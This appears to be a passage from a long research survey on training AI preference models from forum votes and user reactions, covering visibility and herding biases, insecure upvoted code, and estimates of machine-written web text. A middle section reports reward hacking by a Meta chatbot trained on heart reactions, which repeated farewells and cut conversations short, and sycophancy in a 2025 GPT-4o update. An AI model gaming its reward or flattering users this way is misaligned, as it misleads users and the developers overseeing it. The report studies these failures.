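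Given pairs of comments from 2013, the vote scorer picked the comment with more votes 68.3% of the time. A method that used only the average feedback for each word got 57.1%, and one that used only length got 53.1%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the scorer had learned something about votes, though it was still wrong on almost a third of pairs.

Gao and colleagues also asked people to compare 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. A weighted sum of the three feedback scorers' outputs agreed with their choices only 62.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.2% when the researchers multiplied that sum by the output of another scorer, which estimated whether a person had written the reply. The feedback scorers were trained only on human comments, which presumably contained few of the faults found in the machine's replies. The same problem could arise whenever a developer uses old forum votes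 to judge new model outputs, although the models of 2020 made cruder mistakes than current ones.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues published in its current form in 2023, holds 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums where people ask for help, on subjects from cooking to law. It deals with early visibility differently, by including a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted no earlier than the other. An earlier comment may score higher just because more people have seen it, so when a later comment scores higher, it is more likely that readers preferred it.

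If the faulty answer in the database example was posted first, the rule excludes the pair for as long as that answer leads. If the safe answer later overtakes it, the pair enters the dataset with the right label. The rule doesn't help when the faulty answer was posted later and gets more votes because it is shorter. According to the dataset's documentation, the preferred comment "is not necessarily the more factual one", and voters can see the current score, which may influence them.

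The team trained two scorers on these pairs and on judgements of chatbot answers that people had been asked to give. The larger, with 3 billion parameters, reached 72.8% accuracy on the test data, and the smaller, with 780 million, did almost as well at 72.0%. The documentation warns of poor results when a scorer trained on one forum is used on an unrelated one, for instance when a scorer trained on cooking is used on cars. In a test on the cooking forum, the team improved accuracy on most pairs by training only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the score of the other, with no more than five pairs from any post.

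### Votes as preparation for requested judgements

Developers can also train a preference model on votes before fine-tuning it on judgements they have paid for. Askell and colleagues called this preference model pretraining. They first trained a language model, then trained it on millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally fine-tuned it on a small set of pairs for the specific task. The Wikipedia pairs came from corrections, in which editors marked another editor's change as suspected vandalism and quickly reverted it.

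The benefit was measured as extra accuracy from the same number of fine-tuning pairs, averaged over tests on summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less, so the extra stage is most useful when requested judgements are scarce. All three sources helped, even though forum answers have little in common with, say, ethical judgements.

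The form of the pairs affected how well this worked. The researchers replaced each preference for A over B with two new comparisons, in which A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad" and B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". The model then learned which label fits a text instead of a fine ranking of texts. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and about 2 points with 5,000.

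The researchers' explanation is that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking if the next task ranks things differently. To check this, they made up a ranking of 676 symbols and pretrained models on increasingly scrambled versions of it. Once the ranking was scrambled enough, pretraining gave worse results than no pretraining. Good-or-bad labels did about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking, so they are a compromise for developers who don't know how closely forum users' preferences match the final task.

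Pretraining on the pairwise loss alone transferred poorly, and was often worse than skipping this pretraining. It worked once the researchers also trained the model to predict the text of the better answer in each pair. They suspect that the pairwise loss alone lets a model rely on trivial features such as length.

### The same idea at a larger scale

Vote pairs are still in use. *PrefPalette* (2025) draws 10,000 from each of 680 Reddit forums, about 6.8 million in all. WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the fullest account of how useful such pairs are with more recent models. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested the resulting scorers on benchmarks that ask which of two answers is better. The table gives their accuracy in percent and that of ArmoRM, an existing open preference model.

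| Source of training pairs | Chatbot users' choices (PPE-Human) | Correct against incorrect answers (PPE-Objective) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Its mathematics forum only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM, for comparison | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

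Stack Exchange was the best source on every benchmark, and its scorer beat ArmoRM on two of the five. The Reddit scorer was only five points better than chance at predicting chatbot users' choices. Votes from the mathematics forum alone worked almost as well as votes from the whole network, which suggests that much of what the scorer learned had little to do with the subject. This seems to conflict with the Stanford warning about unrelated forums. But the Stanford team was predicting votes in other Reddit communities, each with its own habits, whereas Stack Exchange forums share a format and strict moderation.

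The two projects also differ on whether wide margins are better. In WorldPM, training on pairs whose scores differed by one or two votes gave results similar to training on pairs that differed by eleven or more, except that it did about five points worse on RewardBench and four points better on RM-Bench. A developer who discards all close pairs may therefore lose a lot of data for little gain.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then scaled up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With more pairs, the models got steadily better at detecting planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point. On questions with a known correct answer, the largest model improved on all six tests and the smallest on none. But on tests that reflect the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more pairs didn't improve models of any size.

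Length explains part of this. Early in training, the scorer was right in 82% of the pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. With more training pairs, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, and the answers it picked became shorter. Some of the tests of taste favour long, heavily formatted answers, so this improvement lowers the scorer's results on them. Once the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly did better than the 7-billion one, but more training pairs still did not help.

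These results limit the practical value of votes. In mathematics and programming, developers can increasingly check answers by rule, such as by running tests on code. They need preference models most where no such rule exists, but the extra votes did not help there. Wang, Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest better annotation as a way to make progress on matters of taste.

Training on votes before fine-tuning on requested judgements was clearly useful. The team fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on two separate sets, one of about 7,000 comparisons and one of about 800,000. On the code part of RM-Bench, the small set gave 60.8% without votes and 69.3% with them, and the large set gave 72.2% without votes. Votes therefore closed three-quarters of the gap between the two sets on code, but only a third of it on mathematics. This is a rough measure of how many comparisons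 votes can replace, because the sets differ in quality as well as size. With the large set, votes raised the code score by just over a point and lowered the mathematics score by more than a point and a half.

The team also fine-tuned a vote-trained scorer on the company's own preference data and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 64.5 on an internal programming benchmark and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 when the scorer had not learned from votes. The public benchmarks in the table all date from 2024, so they are a weak guide to how well such a scorer would judge the subtler errors of current models.

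### Training on "love" reactions at Meta

In these experiments, votes helped to build a scorer or prepare one for other data. Two companies have gone further and made people's reactions part of the reward for a product. They collected these reactions from users talking to their own models in chat products, not from crawled web pages.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response, partly because it correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who like a product may simply give more hearts.

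Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart. The researchers built a set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a response would get one. The model classifies single responses instead of comparing pairs. Its training data counts every response without a heart as a negative example, though most users who liked a response probably did nothing. The model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

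However, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

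| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The strongest version raised the number of hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 responses. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The responses became more cheerful in tone, while their average length hardly changed.

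The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The most strongly trained version began ending conversations before users had finished, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The paper's introduction claims gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its figures do not support this for the version that gained 28%. The milder version supports the method better, since it lost much less helpfulness and showed no repetitive farewells.

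The scorer correctly predicted that hearts would increase. However, the learned reward is an imperfect prediction of the reaction, which is itself an imperfect measure of a good answer. More data and a larger scorer can improve the prediction, but the reaction would still be an imperfect measure even if the scorer predicted every heart correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the second gap on a larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used through ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the following Sunday. On the Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem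 to too much attention to short-term feedback and gave ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift.

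The thumbs data are one suspected cause among several. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. It still describes the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Praise seems less reliable than criticism, as it was in the chat logs where users thanked models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

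The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the update, but if a model has learned to please the people who rate it, measuring whether they are pleased will not expose the problem. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. It has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the user tests look good.

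### What carries over to votes on the web

Some of this behaviour probably depends on the chat setting. A heart at the end of a conversation is a way of saying goodbye, unlike a forum vote. The person who gives a thumbs-up is also the one the model has flattered. Most forum voters are bystanders, so they have less reason to reward flattery of the asker, but they may reward agreement with the forum's opinions. The asker's choice of an accepted answer is closer to a thumbs-up, and WorldPM counted it as only one vote.

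The gap between how people react to an answer and how good it is carries over to the preference model. A scorer that predicted forum votes perfectly would still rank the destructive command first for as long as voters did. The harm depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for the score. A filter that drops low-scoring answers can only shift a model towards things people already write and upvote. Reinforcement learning can go further, until the model writes something that no forum member would have written but that gets a very high reward.

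The order of training matters too. In WorldPM's reinforcement learning, the reward model was trained last on the company's own preference data, which could correct what it had learned from votes. At Meta and OpenAI, reactions entered the reward directly and competed with the other goals. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting predicted hearts only for responses that already score high on helpfulness. The equivalent for the forum would be to use votes only to choose among commands that have passed a trial run on a copy of the database.

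## What a vote measures: quality, visibility, herding and taste

An answer can rank first on a forum page because readers prefer it, or because most of them saw it first. Both cases produce the same training pair for a preference model. How much a developer can learn from votes therefore depends on how closely scores reflect readers' opinions and on whether readers judge well.

### How readers add up to a score

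Suppose V people see an answer, and each upvotes it with probability u and downvotes it with probability d. Its expected score is V · (u − d). The answer's quality affects u and d, but so do its readers' tastes and the score already shown beside it. V depends mostly on when the answer was posted and where the site displays it.

When a site sorts answers by score, V depends on earlier votes. Suppose 1,000 people read the top answer about inactive accounts and only 300 scroll down to the next one. Readers' opinions don't depend on the order, so the safe answer always gains five points per 100 readers and the destructive one gains three. If the destructive answer starts on top, it ends with 30 points to the safe answer's 15 and stays on top. If the safe answer starts on top, it wins by 50 to 9.

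Sites partly counter this by ranking older posts lower. According to Stoddard's *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), Reddit in 2014 ranked the links within a forum by log S − a/750, where S is the vote score and a is the age in minutes. With a base-10 logarithm, a link needs ten times the score of one posted 12.5 hours later to rank equally. The logarithm also gives early votes more weight, because going from 1 point to 10 raises a link as much as going from 10 to 100.

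Stoddard measured how an article's starting position affects its upvotes on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. The comparison covered only articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. The page an article started on depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

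The hour of posting matters too. Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017) report in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* that on a Reddit forum for pictures of cute animals, posts from around 6 a.m. Eastern time averaged about 64 points and posts from around 7 a.m. about 93. Even posts made at almost the same time can score very differently. Of two cat pictures posted there 13 seconds apart, one got more than 1,600 upvotes and the other fewer than 20.

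Voters are also a particular group, even excluding bots. Stack Overflow requires 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*), so a newcomer who loses a table by running the destructive command may not be able to downvote it. According to research summarised in *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), people on Reddit mostly vote after glancing at the title, without properly reading the content or the discussion.

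### Parallel worlds and random votes

Each post on an ordinary website has only one history, so nobody can see how it would have done with different early voters. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that ran several histories at once. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

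A song's quality was measured by its popularity in the group without download counts, where people chose independently. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which sorted the songs by downloads instead of placing them at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

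These results don't show whether the counts changed people's opinions or only what they paid attention to. Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data by Krumme and colleagues, which found that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If the same is true on a forum, herding would mainly mislead readers who stop at the first answer.

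A larger experiment suggests that opinions shift as well. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a social news site and randomly gave each new comment an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Over five months, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, which users viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013). Science News' *Online ‘likes’ multiply themselves* reports that the first person to see a comment with a random upvote was 32% more likely to rate it positively. The single upvote raised final scores by 25% on average, according to Taylor's *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013).

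Random downvotes had no such lasting effect on average. Some readers followed them and others corrected them, and the two responses cancelled out. Taylor adds that the random votes drew more people into voting but did not noticeably change what kind of people voted, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. The site's layout supports this reading, because it sorted comments by recency and an extra upvote did not move a comment up the page.

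On Reddit, a vote changes both the score that readers see and the position of the post. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger (2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*) used a program to randomly upvote, downvote or leave alone 93,019 posts and, in a separate experiment, new comments. (The paper gives two totals for the comments, 96,486 and 128,316.) The program acted after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the score and subtracted their own vote.

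| Where the random vote went | Effect of an upvote on the final score | Effect of a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | none on average |
| Reddit posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit comments | no significant change in the average | −37.4% |

Downvotes probably have a large effect on Reddit comments because they make them less visible. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a long thread one downvote could push a comment out of sight. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they still see the comment, as they did on the site that sorted by recency.

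The averages also don't show that most posts get few votes. At least half of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments got no votes at all. A few very popular posts therefore strongly influence the percentages, and one random upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. One or two people can decide whether a low-scoring post passes a threshold such as OpenAI's cut-off of 3 karma for WebText.

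### How closely popularity follows quality

The experiments establish that luck and herding affect scores, but not how much of the difference between scores they account for. Stoddard tried to estimate this from ordinary voting, using records of Reddit and Hacker News taken every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014. Here an article's quality means the score it would have got if the site had shown every article to the same number of people, without any scores or comment counts. The model assumes that the expected number of votes on article i during an interval is

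exp(q_i + p + β_age · a + β_score · log S),

where q_i stands for the article's appeal, p for its position on the page, a for its age in hours and S for the score that readers could see. Since the terms add up inside an exponential, each cause multiplies the number of votes. An article that moves around the rankings appears in several positions, which makes it possible to separate p from q_i.

As a check, Stoddard applied a similar model to the eight music worlds and used it to predict downloads in a ninth, where songs appeared in random order without download counts. The predictions were too low by a roughly constant factor but otherwise matched the real downloads closely.

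On Hacker News, estimated quality and final score had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly. On five Reddit forums, the correlation ranged from 0.54 for world news to 0.75 for a forum on surprising facts. In the music experiment, it was 0.57. Articles of similar quality could get very different scores, but a mediocre article rarely became one of the most popular, and a very good one rarely ended near the bottom.

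This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on votes, but Stoddard's estimates of quality come from the same votes as the scores, so a lucky run of votes raises both and probably inflates the correlation. The data also exclude articles that hardly anyone saw. Only 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 articles posted to Hacker News during the study ever entered the main ranking, and many of the rest may have been good. Medvedev and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

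Stoddard's results are compatible with the experiments. A random upvote that raises the average score by 11% matters little when one post has 2 points and another has 2,000. The bigger problem is that posts can be overlooked before most readers have seen them. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that people liked a text, but a low score often means only that few people saw it. A developer who pairs a popular answer with a neglected one can be more confident that the popular answer is good than that the neglected one is bad.

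Even a perfect correlation would only connect scores to what readers like, not to whether an answer is right.

### Popular answers that are insecure or out of date

Programming answers allow a better test, because researchers can judge the code independently of the votes. Fischer and colleagues examined answers on Java security, such as how to encrypt data or set up a secure connection. They concentrated on code that appeared in more than one answer, labelled it by hand against a list of known weaknesses, and found 785 secure and 644 insecure answers. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

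Part of that gap is due to visibility. The insecure answers were in threads with 36,508 views on average, compared with 18,713 for the secure ones. Dividing the average scores by the average views reduces the insecure answers' advantage from a factor of 2.8 to 1.4. This correction is rough because views are counted for the whole thread. Some of the insecure answers may also date from a time when experts still accepted the methods they used. Still, these figures give no evidence that voters favoured secure code.

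The askers did no better when they chose which answers to accept. Of the 536 accepted answers in the study, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Keeping only accepted answers would therefore have left the share of insecure code unchanged.

This is probably because people vote for answers that solve their immediate problem. Of the answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure, and one common weakness was code that trusts every certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity. Such code makes an error message disappear at once, but it does harm only if someone later impersonates the server, after the asker has moved on.

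Answers may have become more secure since then. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated a different study of insecure code with newer data, and the share of accepted answers with at least one insecure snippet had fallen from 9.8% to 2.2%. These rates are not comparable with the 45%, which covers only answers about security, but the drop is a reason not to apply old error rates to the site today.

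Some answers become wrong over time but usually keep the upvotes they collected while they were correct. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers that a commenter had called "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". Of these, 44.1% were accepted answers. Only about a fifth were updated, and the researchers found no case in which the asker then moved the acceptance to a newer answer.

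Users left such a comment on 58.4% of the obsolete answers within 24 hours of the answer being posted, so those answers were probably out of date from the start.

A warning does not necessarily lower an answer's score. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, a study of insecure code that ended up in Android apps, reports that insecure answers with a security warning had significantly higher scores than those without. Popular answers may attract more people who notice the flaw. Either way, a model developer who keeps an answer's score but discards its comments loses the more useful part of the reaction.

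### Tone, humour and agreement

Voters also respond to how a text sounds. Medvedev and colleagues describe a model that Zayats and Ostendorf built to predict the scores of Reddit comments from their timing, place in the discussion and wording. Jokes tended to score higher than the model predicted, and controversial comments lower.

The second result follows partly from subtracting downvotes from upvotes. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. This favours comments that nobody dislikes over those that divide readers, whichever side is right. In a forum where most members share an opinion, a comment that agrees with them has an advantage.

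The best recent evidence on style comes from *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), a study of Reddit Answers. This search feature retrieves comments from across Reddit and uses a language model to combine them into one reply. The researchers created 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice and support forums, submitted each three times, and collected the 14.68 million comments in the retrieved threads. They then compared the comments that Reddit Answers listed or quoted with others from the same thread.

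Score was the strongest predictor of whether Reddit Answers selected a comment. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank within its thread multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of its thread and arrived 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for comments left out. Only 0.53% of selected comments had a score of zero or below, against 5.1% of all comments. Any advantage that early comments had with voters therefore carries over to Reddit Answers.

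The researchers also asked which kinds of language go with high votes and which with selection:

| Feature of the comment | Community votes | Selection by Reddit Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language | higher | higher |
| Personal experience | lower | lower |
| Positive emotion | lower | lower |
| Negative emotion | slightly higher | no clear difference |
| Toxic language | slightly higher | no clear difference overall, but lower among equally visible comments |

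Voters and the system largely agree, but their shared preference for formal prose over personal experience is not obviously a preference for better advice. A first-person account may be the best answer for someone who wants to know what living with a diagnosis is like. Score and position accounted for only 37% of the system's bias against personal experience, and the rest remained when the researchers compared equally visible comments. These are all correlations, and a comment may do well because it is more relevant, which the researchers could not measure directly. The findings on visibility, formality and personal experience held up when they checked for this, but several smaller ones did not.

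The system is stricter than the voters only on toxic language. A model trained only on Reddit scores would learn the voters' slight preference for such language, unless another part of training counteracted it.

Evidence about length is mixed. Among the Reddit comments that Gao and colleagues studied, length alone was barely better than chance at picking the one with more votes. The audit of Reddit Answers found that the system clearly favoured longer comments and slightly favoured directive wording such as "should" and "must". A confident tone might also win votes from people who cannot check an answer, but the audit's finding is about which comments the system chose, not how people voted.

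### Luck averages out and shared bias does not

These flaws matter for training if more data doesn't remove them. Suppose each independent voter has a 55% chance of favouring the better of two answers. A majority of 101 voters then picks the better answer 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 picks it 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 45% instead, because something about the worse answer appeals to people, the majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time and the majority of 1,001 almost never. The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, gives the general result that a large enough crowd of independent voters makes even a slight tendency in either direction almost certain to prevail.

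Herding makes votes depend on one another, which reduces their value. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then n votes carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 votes are worth about 20, and no number of further votes would raise that above 20. A score in the thousands is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

But a developer doesn't need every thread to be right, because a preference model learns from millions of them. Say that clear answers would beat unclear ones in a proportion p of fair contests, and that luck reverses the result in a proportion ε of threads. The clear answer then wins in

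ε + (1 − 2ε)p

of them. If p is 70% and ε is 20%, that makes 62%. The model still learns to prefer clear answers, though it needs about three times as many pairs to establish this with the same confidence. Salganik and colleagues found that early luck favoured different songs in different worlds, and luck of that kind cancels out over many threads.

Voters' shared preferences stay the same from thread to thread. If people usually upvote the code that makes the error message go away, a million more threads will only teach the model to favour such code more reliably. The bias can also grow when models train repeatedly on text chosen by the same kind of voter.

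Luck can turn into bias when it is correlated with some feature of the text. Early answers get more votes, and people who answer within minutes have had less time to write and check. A model that learns from these scores may prefer short, unchecked answers, even if readers would have liked the slower ones better had they seen both. Even a very large dataset therefore needs to be corrected for timing.

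### What a crowd can judge

Condorcet's result suggests that the usefulness of votes depends on whether a typical voter is more likely than not to recognise the better answer. Votes are useful for jokes and cat pictures, whose quality is mostly a matter of how much people like them. They are also useful where readers can check whether an answer works. On programming forums, many readers try the code and have reason to vote it down if it fails. This may be why training on more Stack Exchange votes made the largest model in WorldPM better at questions with known answers.

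The same readers cannot see whether the code is secure, and votes were an unhelpful or misleading guide to its security. Medical and legal advice is similarly hard to judge, because the person who follows it finds out much later whether it was right and seldom comes back to vote. The destructive command is an intermediate case, because a trial run exposes the damage but a quick reading does not.

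A crowd can thus judge some questions within a subject well and others badly. A developer who trusts votes across a whole programming forum gets reliable judgements of whether code runs, but nearly worthless judgements of whether it is safe.

### Correcting for timing, position and ignorance

Comparing posts made at about the same time removes much of the effect of timing on their scores. Hessel and colleagues paired pictures posted to the same Reddit forum, at most 30 seconds apart in the busiest forums. They kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 20 points and one was at least twice the other. They rejected the simpler method of dividing each score by that hour's average, because one very popular post raises the average and so lowers the adjusted scores of the other posts from that hour.

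To test whether the remaining differences depended on content, they asked people to guess which post in each pair had won. People were right 60% of the time for cats and cute animals and 73% for food. Chance would give 50%, so content mattered, but people still guessed many pairs wrong. In one pair, 83% chose a cute rabbit over a blurred photograph of a duck, but the duck had won by 115 points to 10. Early votes and the order in which readers saw the posts may explain some of these wrong guesses, and matching posts by time cannot remove either effect.

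Comparisons within a thread, like those in the Reddit Answers audit, remove differences between threads but not the effect of answer order, which is why the Stanford dataset adds a rule about timestamps. Stoddard's model corrects for position directly, but it needs each post's score and position at many points in time. A crawler that visits a page once cannot collect these records, but the platforms have them and could include them in the data they license.

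Reposts offer another correction, because each submission of the same picture or video gets different early voters, much like a song in the parallel music worlds. Stoddard found that, among videos with over a million YouTube views that became popular on Reddit, 59% did so on the first attempt and the others needed at least one repost. Averaging over the attempts would give a fairer score than any single one. Developers who remove duplicates before they look at votes lose this information, but they could combine the scores of the copies first.

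None of these methods corrects a preference that most voters share. For that, a developer needs better judges or a different kind of evidence. General reputation is a poor basis for giving some users' votes more weight. Of 72 security answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 26 (36%) were insecure, compared with 45% overall, and the gap could be due to chance in so small a sample. People earn reputation for popular answers on any subject, from voters who miss the same flaws. A community of security specialists might judge better if it selects its voters by tested knowledge of security rather than popularity.

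Later outcomes are more promising because they do not depend on what voters noticed at the time. Acceptance is a weak example, since it records only that an answer satisfied one asker on one day. A developer could also run the code, check it against current versions of the software, or look for comments posted after the votes. Zhang and colleagues searched for obsolete answers using only the text of the thread. Their search selects an answer if a comment on it contains one of four keywords and that keyword appears nowhere in the question or its answers. When they checked a sample of 669 results by hand, 75% were obsolete. That is accurate enough to flag an answer for a closer check, but the search finds only problems that someone mentioned in a comment.

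## How model-written text is posted and rated on the web

People's reactions can improve a later model's training text only if people choose among machine-written outputs before posting them or judge them afterwards. There is good evidence that people choose among generated pictures, but little that they do the same with text. Forum users judge machine-written text, usually without knowing that a model wrote it, but much of the machine-written web has no votes or comments.

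### How much of the web models write

Estimates depend on detectors, programs that use a text's wording to judge whether a model wrote it. A detector flags some human text by mistake and misses some machine text. Suppose it flags a share e of human pages and a share s of machine-written ones, and the true share of machine-written pages is p. The share it flags is then

f = s·p + e·(1 − p), which gives p = (f − e) / (s − e).

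With s = 72% and e = 4.5%, a detector that flags 20% of pages implies a true share of about 23%.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a more detailed version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported the uncorrected share of pages that a detector flagged. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose text is mostly machine-written, judging each site from 15 pages.

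| Study | What it counts | Machine-written share | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 24% | Flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022; caught about 72% of machine-written English and 36% of other languages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
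| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites, mid-2025 | 35% | None on texts of more than 50 words in the researchers' own tests |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January to July 2026 | 20.9% | Flagged 0.12% of human sites; missed about 2% of machine-written ones, but far more from the newest models |

The two estimates for pages of any age are hard to reconcile. Both teams ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on Common Crawl pages, but Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% among English-only pages, while Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center put it at 10%. Correcting the 10% figure with the formula above, using the same 72%, raises it only to about 13%. The teams set different detection thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which may explain some of the gap. Pew chose its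 threshold to match a commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages Pew checked. For English pages as a whole, any share from a tenth to a third therefore seems possible.

The estimates for recent pages agree more closely. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The figure for new sites from He and Govindan fell from 25.0% in the first half of 2025 to 20.9% in 2026, but the decline probably reflects weaknesses in their detector. The detector missed all 67 sites they made in September 2026 with an updated commercial site builder, and every site they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

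Most of these counts include text that a model only edited. Someone who has a model polish a page they wrote has at least chosen what to say, so the machine-written share doesn't measure how much text people have left unread.

### Forums and Wikipedia

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) cites an estimate that models wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, compared with about 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. Quora has votes, as Reddit does, so voting alone does not keep machine text off a site.

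In a study of 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024, the highest monthly share of machine-written comments was 8.5%, on a forum for teenagers. The researchers counted only long comments that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Lowering that threshold to 95% doubled the estimate, so the true share could be much higher. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments in communities for factual questions had fallen by 5.7% relative to other communities. But GPT-4o was the only model tested whose comments its detector could reliably recognise, so the result is little evidence about comments written by newer models.

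La Cava and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles as likely model-written. Its detectors were set to flag about 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. Automated writing on Wikipedia is much older than language models. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), the first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results, and automated programs wrote over half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions.

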